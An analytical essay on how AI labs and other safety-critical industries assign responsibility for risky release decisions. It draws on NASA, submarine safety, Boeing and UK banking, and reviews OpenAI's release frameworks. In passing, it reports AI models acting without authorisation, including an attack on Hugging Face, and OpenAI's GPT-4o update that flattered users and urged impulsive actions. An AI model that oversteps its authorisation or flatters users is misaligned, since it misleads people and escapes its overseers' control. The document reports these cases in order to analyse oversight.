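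Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, which might give him an interest in damaging a competitor, but this probably doesn't explain what he wrote, because he was harsher about OpenAI's staff than about Anthropic's. Giving up the shares is good evidence he was sincere, though it can't show he was right about what his colleagues felt.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's post, judging by the two ID numbers. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his reply. He wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic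 was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low.

Hubinger wrote "we", counting himself among the people who lack a plan. He could hardly have said that the problem belonged to someone else, because he has written on the forum LessWrong, as evhub, that one of his team's core responsibilities is to find places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted a longer reply in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers continue despite the risk because of "commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers, but he did not say how much each reason mattered. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the executive in the 3% case might be more concerned about AI than the engineers are and still refuse to move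 the launch date.

Marks used "AI developers" when he explained why the work continues and "I" when he described his own research, which he hopes will make extinction less likely. He left it unclear whether he is one of the people who continue despite the risk. Safety research also has commercial value because few customers want a model that misbehaves, so a safety researcher helps the company compete even without aiming to.

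People who stay usually reason that the company will build the technology anyway and that careful people can make it less dangerous. Joe Carlsmith, who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, discussed safety-minded people at AI companies in an essay about his own move. The argument for staying has some force, because outsiders can't examine models that a company has not released. But almost nothing the company does can count against the argument, because worse behavior makes careful people seem more necessary. Someone who stays for this reason could guard against that by writing down in advance what would make them leave.

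The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* treats Coxon's departure and Hubinger's decision to stay as opposite answers to the same argument about the race. But both men could have made the right decision, because Coxon worked on making models more capable and Hubinger works on making them safer. If racing is the problem, a pretraining researcher slows the race slightly by leaving, while a safety researcher who leaves may only make it more dangerous.

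### The companies' replies and the July letter

Anthropic did not dispute that its technology was dangerous. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that on 13 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. The company told CBS that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry, and told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged the dangers of AI. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution".

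The day before his CNN interview, Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He and Coxon differ slightly less than paddo suggests, whose view is that Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and prescribed the opposite treatment. Coxon wrote only that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He told TIME that, as a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic has argued for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate.

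Coxon and Amodei differ more on who should decide. Coxon wrote that nobody should enter the race's final stage "from a private company's Slack" (workplace chat software). According to paddo, Amodei would have Anthropic set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch.

At Thiokol, Boisjoly and Thompson could at least hope that their managers would change their minds once they understood the danger. A worried engineer at Anthropic can't hope for that if Amodei, the chief executive, already shares the fear and has decided to continue.

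Staff at several companies had already sought outside help in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government published on 28 July. The signatories asked the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Pachocki, and Lichtenberg adds that Anthropic's co-founders signed too.

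In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. The letter was therefore hardly a protest against the signatories' employers, yet many signatories hid their names. When akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) were anonymous. Some may have signed before they knew what their employers thought.

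The signatories did not promise to slow down their own work, so a critic could say that they were handing responsibility to Washington. But they acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If that is true, only a rule that binds every lab would work, and asking for one is a way of taking responsibility. Otherwise, the signatories let their own companies off too lightly.

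### Whether "we have no choice" works like a commercial label

Leike and Hitzig thought leaders had made a choice, while Adler thought competition had left the labs with little choice. Coxon heard the same argument about competition from colleagues. Hearing "we have no choice" from an executive might make engineers as passive as hearing "this is a commercial call", but probably for different reasons.

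A business frame works by keeping people from thinking about the danger. The race argument depends on the danger, because the reason to stay ahead is that a less careful company would do more harm. So an engineer who accepts it is still thinking about hospitals, and may have concluded after much thought that they are safer if her company wins. In the experiments by Rees and colleagues, reminders about the hospitals helped people with a business frame, but they would achieve little with an engineer who had already reached that conclusion.

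The race argument also leaves nobody to hold responsible, because it lets everyone from the junior tester to the chief executive pass responsibility on. Calling a decision commercial lets only the engineers do that. An executive who says "this is my call" has at least identified who will answer for the launch. One who says that competitors forced the company to launch is declining responsibility too, and the competitors can say the same. In Thompson's terms this is an excuse of compulsion, and he would ask what options the executive had.

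The argument for staying in the race can still be a good one, depending on the numbers. Suppose a company believes that a disaster is 10% likely if it builds superintelligence first and 20% likely if a less careful rival does. If the company drops out, the risk is 20%. If it stays in with an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%. But its presence also makes the rival hurry. If that adds three percentage points to the risk, whoever wins, staying in is still slightly safer, at 18%. If it adds eight, the risk is 23%, and the company should drop out.

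None of the replies to Coxon include figures for how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, or how much its presence speeds them up. Every company also has a motive to believe it is the careful one. Coxon told Axios that people at Anthropic sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. If two companies each think the other is twice as dangerous, at least one of them is wrong, but both will keep developing AI and will hurry to do it.

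Axios compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, a promise to slow down is worthless unless someone can enforce it. But a lab that would prefer to slow down as long as the others did needs only good evidence that they have. Marks says many staff "desperately want to slow down". If their leaders agree, they could commit their companies in advance to slowing down when competitors do, with outside inspectors to check. A sincere company would lose little by making this commitment, whereas one that wanted to win for commercial reasons would look for a way out of it.

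Labs also have more choice than the argument implies. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. She also reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A short pause shows that competition doesn't determine every date, though it doesn't show that a company could safely leave the race for good. In the 3% case, the engineers want a delay of perhaps a week or two.

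The argument that a company must stay in the race is most misleading when executives apply it to small decisions. Even if the company is right to stay in the race, it doesn't necessarily have to launch a chatbot on Tuesday with a safeguard that fails 3% of the time. The engineers can ask which competitor is about to release what, and what the company would lose by waiting two weeks. If nobody can tell them, "we have no choice" serves the same purpose as calling the decision commercial. Where companies are competing for customers, even the executive may find it hard to tell the race argument from a commercial reason.

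### Who speaks, and about whom

In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised after the report, and the company dropped the terms.

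The next month, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that confidentiality agreements silenced the few people who could hold the companies to account. They asked the companies not to enforce agreements against criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously. Two years later most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* gave their names, but they were asking for something their employers supported. (California has since given some lab staff legal protection when they report serious risks.)

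Equity can also encourage alarming statements, because a warning that a company's technology could take over the world can make the technology seem more valuable. Axios cites critics who say that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. This explanation is less likely for Coxon, who has no Anthropic shares, but it remains possible for people who still work at the labs. Current employees may also soften what they say. Carlsmith showed his essay to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

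Publicity determines which statements people hear. By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's announcement and far more than Sharma's. The Wall Street Journal had published its exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before the post, which paddo calls an ordinary press embargo. Lambert agrees that Coxon coordinated with the media, and thinks he was sincere and had no idea how far his post would spread. Lichtenberg points out that a claim can spread because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether Coxon described his colleagues accurately.

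People who resign in protest have, almost by definition, not handed off responsibility. Leike, Hitzig and Coxon can describe their own objections first-hand, but anything they say about colleagues who stopped objecting is inferred from conversations. Coxon's conversations may also have been unusual, because a researcher who is thinking of quitting over safety will tend to confide in people who share the worry. Those people may call the race inevitable partly to explain to him, and to themselves, why they aren't leaving too.

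Hubinger and Marks corroborate Coxon's claim that people at Anthropic believe the technology could kill everyone, but they don't confirm that their colleagues have become fatalistic. Lambert thinks a substantial group of lab employees shares Coxon's views but isn't sure it is a majority. The employees most likely to have handed off responsibility are probably among those who did not resign, reply to Coxon or sign a letter.

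## Safety authority and personal accountability in other industries

Coxon and the others who left AI labs could argue with their managers, resign or go to the newspapers, but none of them is known to have had the power to stop a release. Other industries have given some safety staff that power. They have also made named people sign for decisions, let a company's own engineers act for its regulator, and required companies to prove that a system is safe before using it. These arrangements address different steps in the process by which calling a decision commercial makes engineers feel less responsible for safety and do less work on it.

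### NASA's technical authority

Stop authority mainly weakens the last link. If someone outside the programme can block a launch, it matters less that an engineer inside it has given up or thinks the decision belongs to managers. Stop authority can also weaken the first link, because managers can't easily treat a safety requirement as a business matter if they have no right to waive it.

After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office at headquarters in July 1986, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head of the office had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere. Safety staff at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

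On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. NASA had told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. But the Board found that engineers couldn't even get photographs of the wing, because managers had decided the photographs were unnecessary. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a "maintenance" issue, much as GM's committees regarded a stalling car as an inconvenience. The right to stop an operation is of little use when people have learned to see the problem as harmless.

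The Board recommended an independent technical authority funded directly by headquarters. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted a Board member, Stephen Turcotte, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, only the authority could waive technical standards, and it would also verify launch readiness and decide what counted as an anomaly. This last power is the most relevant to labels, because it would have stopped the shuttle's managers from deciding on their own that foam strikes were a maintenance issue.

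NASA now shares these powers among engineering, safety and medical staff, whom it pays separately from the programmes. An older NASA guide, *Waiver FAQs*, describes their directions on technical requirements as binding unless the programme appeals to a higher level. But in its governance handbook, NASA (2020) keeps the programme manager "ultimately responsible" for safety. That seems wise, because otherwise a manager could hand off responsibility to these staff, reasoning that anything they hadn't stopped must be safe.

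The handbook, last revised in December 2023, also sets out a formal dissent process. Team members who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. If they dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their own positions, then present them together to the next level of management. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal up to the head of NASA. Anyone who overrules a dissent has to explain why to the dissenter and to their own superiors. Under these rules, once an engineer had asked for a formal dissent, the managers at Marshall could not have kept the O-ring argument at their own level.

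However, a dissent must have "a clear and sound rationale", and Boisjoly could not quantify his concern. Someone also has to start the process. An engineer who disagrees but supports the decision may be accepting a reasonable division of labour or handing off responsibility, and NASA's records would be the same either way.

NASA had all this in place when Boeing's Starliner spacecraft took two astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024. Five thrusters failed on the approach. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes what 66 people told NASA's investigators about how the agency had handled the flight. Before the launch, NASA had accepted the risk of thruster trouble without settling whether the thrusters could stand the heat. Afterwards, some staff felt they had to show the craft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One said opposing the optimists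 was like "pushing a rock uphill". NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, concluded that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds", as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports.

Yet the cautious side won the most important decision, and NASA brought Starliner back empty. Another thruster failed on the way down. If its only remaining backup had failed too, anyone on board would have died. Technical authority may have helped, but NASA could also send the astronauts home on a SpaceX craft, so it had less to lose by being cautious than Thiokol did. Starliner is better evidence that engineers can have formal rights and still feel that the burden of proof is on them.

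### The Navy's submarine safety programme

The Board thought NASA should learn from SUBSAFE, the programme the US Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy believed had happened. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that this would not delay the vessel. They found that 14% of these were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints in total. One or more probably burst. As in the 3% case, people had measured the failure rate, and the schedule limited what they did about it.

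SUBSAFE separates three jobs. Programme managers manage cost, schedule and compliance. A technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A third office audits the work. Before a submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents the evidence in front of the other two, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. A senior officer responsible for submarine programmes then gives the final approval. Programme managers can therefore choose a date, but they can't decide on their own that the submarine meets the requirements.

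The programme also addresses the second link. Everyone who authorises, performs or certifies work on a critical system signs for it. If the records are missing, the Navy will not certify the submarine, however good the work was. Once a year, staff must also listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, with a reminder that people were dying as it happened, which is a strong defence against ethical fading.

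Sullivan counted 16 Navy submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. Only one sank in the next 40 years, the Scorpion in 1968, and it was not SUBSAFE-certified. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, says no certified submarine has ever been lost.

Sullivan's comparison makes SUBSAFE look more effective than it was, though, because many of the 16 losses date from the early decades of submarines. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines (Cochino, Stickleback and Thresher), or one every six years. At that rate, it could have expected to lose six or seven more by the time he testified. The chance of losing at most one would have been about 1%, so the improvement probably wasn't luck. But the Navy was also replacing its old diesel submarines with nuclear ones and changing how it designed and operated them.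 Britain's Royal Navy, which has a smaller fleet and its own safety rules, has lost no submarine at sea since 1951.

A record of losses is also a poor guide to whether people are following the rules. In the mid-1980s the Navy's own reviewers found complacency, and staff who had begun to treat SUBSAFE's standards as goals rather than requirements. No submarine sank as a result. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at the Navy's leading supplier of steel castings for submarines, falsified test results for 32 years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The false results covered about half the castings her foundry made for the Navy. The steel went into 30 submarines, and none sank because of it. In 2017 a laboratory employee noticed that someone had altered the test cards.

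Thomas's fraud shows that a system built on signed evidence can miss false evidence for decades. All 30 submarines survived, which suggests that the Navy's designs have a generous margin for error. That margin may partly explain the loss record, and an AI company would not gain it by adopting SUBSAFE's signatures and audits.

The Board also compared launch failure rates to support its case for independence. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit with no cost or schedule targets, checks US Air Force rockets and writes a formal letter stating whether each is ready for launch. The Board gives a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% for commercial launches. Some of the difference may be because the Air Force used more mature rockets and spent more on each. Comparing flights of the same rocket with and without the check would be much more informative.

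### The engineer's seal

A named sign-off makes it hard for the person who signs to believe that someone else is responsible for the outcome. The oldest version in engineering is the licensed engineer's seal. Under US state laws, an engineer in "responsible charge" of a project personally controls and supervises the work, then seals the plans.

An engineer who seals drawings can be held personally responsible for them, as happened after two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in July 1981, killing 114 people. In the original drawings, both walkways hung from the same long rods. The steel fabricator wanted to replace each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway would hang from the upper one. This change doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, and nobody calculated whether they could bear it. Jack Gillum, who had sealed the drawings, and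 his project engineer, Daniel Duncan, argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. Missouri revoked their licences anyway, and in 1988 an appeals court agreed that an engineer's responsibility for sealed plans could not be passed to the fabricator.

The seal therefore kept the engineers from handing off responsibility in court, but they had already done so on the job, where each side thought the other was checking the connections. A seal can change behaviour only if the engineer remembers what it means when applying it, which gets harder after many drawings.

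A common estimate is that only about a fifth of US engineers are licensed. Most states have an "industrial exemption", which lets people design products for a manufacturer without a licence. The National Society of Professional Engineers opposes the exemption. Manufacturers reply that they are already liable in court for their products, and that a licensing exam in general engineering is a poor test of whether someone can design an ignition switch.

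In 2018, Massachusetts narrowed its exemptions from review by licensed engineers after a gas disaster. That September, a crew in the Merrimack Valley was replacing an old gas main that still had pressure sensors attached to it. When the crew disconnected the main, the sensors detected falling pressure, and the control system pumped high-pressure gas into homes. The explosions and fires killed one person. Federal investigators found that the plans had left out the sensors and that no licensed engineer had reviewed the plans, because the state did not require this review for gas utilities.

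A licensed engineer might well have noticed the sensors, but any competent second reviewer might have too. Researchers could test what the seal adds by tracking accident rates as states end such exemptions at different times, and comparing them with rates in states that only require a second review.

Software engineers have shown little interest in licensing. The US licensing boards offered a software engineering exam from 2013 to 2019, then dropped it because only 81 people had taken it. A seal would also have limited use in the 3% case, where no engineering standard defines when to withhold it.

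### Senior managers in British banks

The UK's Senior Managers Regime puts a similar burden on executives. A parliamentary commission on banking standards reported in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since March 2016, banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and draw up a map showing who is responsible for what. If a bank breaks the rules, regulators can punish the manager in charge of the relevant area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

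At a company with such a regime, an executive who calls the launch a commercial decision would have to check the map of responsibilities. If the safeguard is in her statement of responsibilities, she will answer for the 3%, and if it is in someone else's, that person has a strong reason to object. This is a better answer to the problem of many hands than asking everyone to feel responsible. But it does little to keep engineers from handing off responsibility, and they might assume even more readily that the executive will answer for everything.

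It is hard to say whether conduct has improved. In 2020 one of the two regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority, published an evaluation in which about 95% of the firms it surveyed said that the regime was having a positive effect on behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, which gave them a reason to answer favourably. The other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found in 2019 that many firms had not adapted their training on the new conduct rules to people's actual jobs.

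There have been few punishments to learn from. The best known to engineers concerns TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018 and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that the supplier running the new system was ready. The regulator did not accept the excuse that the supplier had said it was ready, which closely resembles the excuse that "it was a business decision".

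Researchers could run a stronger test by comparing banks, which the regime has covered since 2016, with most other financial firms, which it reached only in December 2019. If the regime works, misconduct should have fallen at banks first. Researchers would still have to separate its effect from that of other reforms, such as rules that let banks take back bonuses. The evidence may soon get harder to collect, because the government proposed in July 2025 to halve the regime's administrative burden, partly in response to firms' complaints about paperwork.

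### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

In aircraft certification, some employees have to represent both their company and the public. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees make many findings on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this, overseen by an FAA office of around 40. Boeing paid these employees and set their schedules, but for part of the day they were, in effect, supposed to act for the FAA.

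One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor had given a false reading. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, and drawing attention to MCAS might have led the FAA to require that training.

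The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. He judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey. Of the authorised employees who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

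The survey suggests fear more than a handoff of responsibility. But the silence about the simulator test could easily have been a handoff, with each person assuming that someone else would report the result or that it was outside their own work. Delegation also meant the FAA could excuse itself by saying it had relied on Boeing.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The new law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and to give them an FAA adviser they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with these employees face civil penalties. The law also extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and set up an expert panel to examine safety culture at companies with delegated powers.

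The panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had reorganised the unit so that managers had fewer chances to interfere or retaliate, but that they could still do so, especially through pay and layoff rankings. It also found a disconnect between senior management and other staff on safety.

A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Workers had opened the panel at the factory, and there was no record of the job. Boeing's rules required a record, as SUBSAFE's do, but the Navy refuses to certify a submarine without its records.

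Pressure on the authorised employees evidently continued after the law changed. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member recognised the problem, so link one held. The case also came to light, which might not have happened before 2020. One incident can't show whether such pressure has become rarer, and a rise in reports could mean that people feel safer reporting it. Repeating the 2016 survey, with the same questions and anonymous answers, would be a better check.

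Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, a job the agency had taken over after the crashes. Boeing and the FAA now issue them in alternate weeks. If the two find defects at different rates on the same production line, that will be unusually good evidence of the effect of delegation.

### Making the operator prove safety

At Thiokol, the engineers lost because they had to prove that the launch was unsafe. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the operator, who must argue in writing, before starting and with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In the 3% example, the company would have to explain who might misuse the chatbot, what its other safeguards would catch and why the remaining risk was tolerable.

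With a safety case, somebody still has to answer the safety question in writing, even if a leader calls the launch date commercial. Engineers also no longer need to win an argument, because a gap in the evidence counts against the launch even if nobody speaks up.

Safety cases became compulsory for Britain's offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended them in 1990. He also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the government department that promoted oil production to the general safety regulator. The government did both, so any later improvement could be due to safety cases, to a regulator with fewer commercial interests, or to the shock of the disaster.

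The most damaging criticism of safety cases followed a Royal Air Force accident. In September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked during in-flight refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before.

In his 2009 report on the Nimrod accident, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the work on the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but presented the task as finished. QinetiQ, a company hired to give independent advice, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. Nearly everyone assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as a way of documenting this. Haddon-Cave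 thought that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

So each of the three organisations relied on the others. The safety case made this worse by giving them a thick document to point to. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, during which officers learned that keeping to a budget helped their careers more than keeping aircraft airworthy.

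In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that one common reason safety work fails is that most of the effort goes into proving that a system is safe instead of making it safe. People whose job is to argue that a product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming the safety case a "risk case" to encourage them to look for evidence of danger instead. A new name alone probably wouldn't achieve much, but paying a separate team to look for flaws in the argument might.

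Reversing the burden of proof also has a drawback. Safety is never certain, so a demanding reviewer can always ask for one more test, even when delay is the greater danger. A good safety case therefore has to compare the risks of launching with those of waiting, and state in advance how much evidence is enough.

### Scapegoats and defensive refusals

Naming one person as responsible makes it easier to blame the wrong person. Mark Forkner, a technical pilot, was the only individual US prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX. They accused him of misleading the FAA about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, but he had not designed the software or promised Southwest a discount. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

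The risk is greatest when someone must sign but has no real power to refuse. If an engineer has one afternoon to review the safeguard, and her manager decides her bonus, her signature mostly protects the manager. A fair system would give her enough time, staff and access to the evidence, and require the executive to sign off on accepting the risk she describes. The British regime's "reasonable steps" test also offers some protection, because a manager who did what a competent person would have done should escape punishment even if things go wrong.

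Someone who fears blame may also refuse too often. Suppose an engineer thinks that signing for a product that causes a disaster would be 200 times as bad for her as refusing to sign. She will sign only if the chance of disaster is below 0.5%. If the public would be better off with any product whose risk is below 2%, she will block products with risks between 0.5% and 2% that should go ahead. Managers will notice, and may look for someone more willing to sign.

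Making it less comfortable for engineers to refuse to approve a product would help, as long as refusing doesn't become dangerous for them. An engineer who refuses could be required to give her reasons and say what evidence would change her mind, and the company could appeal to someone with no stake in the launch date. NASA's technical authorities work roughly like this. Letting people certify test results without having to call the product safe also helps.

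### Safety offices without enough staff

An independent office can lose its power even if it keeps its formal authority. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems* (2026), NASA's outside safety panel wants technical authority to have adequate resources, lasting support from leaders, consistent standards, and independence from cost and schedule. The panel worries about the effect of staff losses. GAO's *NASA* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors, says that NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22% of the total, and that 25 of its 36 major projects have reported effects from the losses.

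Those figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many of its technical authorities left. But paying safety staff from a separate budget protects them only from programme managers, not from a president or chief executive who cuts everyone. The Board considered SUBSAFE relatively well protected from budget pressure, yet Sullivan told Congress in the same year that downsizing made him doubt whether his command could keep supporting and overseeing the work properly.

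Understaffing is dangerous partly because it is hard to see from outside. If reviewers have time to examine only a third of the releases they approve, the company will still have a signature for every one. The programme's engineers may relax because they believe someone else is checking, and the company could end up with less scrutiny than if it had no safety office. A simple safeguard is to bar approval of any release that nobody has reviewed, so that a shortage of reviewers delays releases and gives executives a commercial reason to hire more.

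### Fines that become prices

In the pollution experiments by Tenbrunsel and Messick, a weak fine led people to see cheating as a business decision. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar outside the laboratory, in a study published in 2000. They persuaded six Israeli day-care centres to start fining parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have started thinking of lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers.

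The FAA's proposed fine of $3.1 million equals about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. If a manager can deliver an aircraft on time by pressuring an inspector, a fine of that size could look like an ordinary cost of business. Boeing has much larger reasons to avoid another crash, but the fine doesn't make them any harder for a busy manager to ignore.

Raising fines is one solution, but it won't deter a company that expects never to get caught. The Missouri engineers, by contrast, could not have paid to keep practising in the state. The Navy won't let a submarine dive without its certificate, so the programme manager can't weigh a penalty for missing records against the schedule. A rule that the chatbot cannot ship until the safeguard passes would help the engineers in the 3% case more than a penalty for shipping it early.

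## Checks on release decisions at AI companies

Requiring a product to pass tests before release can catch only the faults someone thought to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that had done well in the company's tests but turned out to flatter users. OpenAI later explained what its staff had noticed before the release and why it went ahead, which AI companies rarely do.

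### The update that flattered users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran automated evaluations of each update, asked experienced staff to talk to the model, and let a small number of users try it. The automated results for the update the post discusses were generally good, and the users liked it. But some of the experienced staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, and OpenAI had no launch test for it.

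OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease about its new model. It launched the model because users had reacted well to it, and finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

Like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had a judgment they couldn't quantify. The numbers that favoured launching were weaker evidence than they looked, because people enjoy flattery and a trial that measures what users like will favour a flattering model. A trial with ten times as many users would only have strengthened the case for launching. OpenAI had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped cause the problem. The test therefore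 had the same flaw as the training, since both relied on what users liked.

OpenAI doesn't report that anyone called the launch a commercial decision, or how the testers felt about it afterwards, so the case is not evidence that the testers handed off responsibility. OpenAI also doesn't say who made the decision.

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before launch, and to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's impression. Previously, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. This is an improvement because a tester's unease now counts as a reason to stop a launch. But OpenAI didn't say who gives the approval, so the public doesn't know whom a tester has to persuade.

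### OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI has stricter rules for models that could contribute to a catastrophe. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company revised ten days before the flattering update, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework concerns severe harm, by which OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

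Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The group cannot block a release by withholding its recommendation, because the chief executive may decide without one. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for a year at a time. The board can reverse the final decision.

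In the 3% case, the failure rate would go into a written report on the safeguards, and a particular person would have to accept the risk before the launch. An executive could still call the launch date a commercial decision, but only after somebody had answered the safety question. That would be much better than letting an executive set the date and ignore the failures. It wouldn't help much if the chief executive read the report and wanted to launch anyway.

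The framework might not apply, though, because an attack on one hospital is far below its threshold for severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the chatbot can't help with attacks on that scale, the decision about the failing safeguard would go through the ordinary launch process, as the GPT-4o update did.

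That second framework forbids OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But its section on who is responsible names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, and no individual. It refers readers to the older framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

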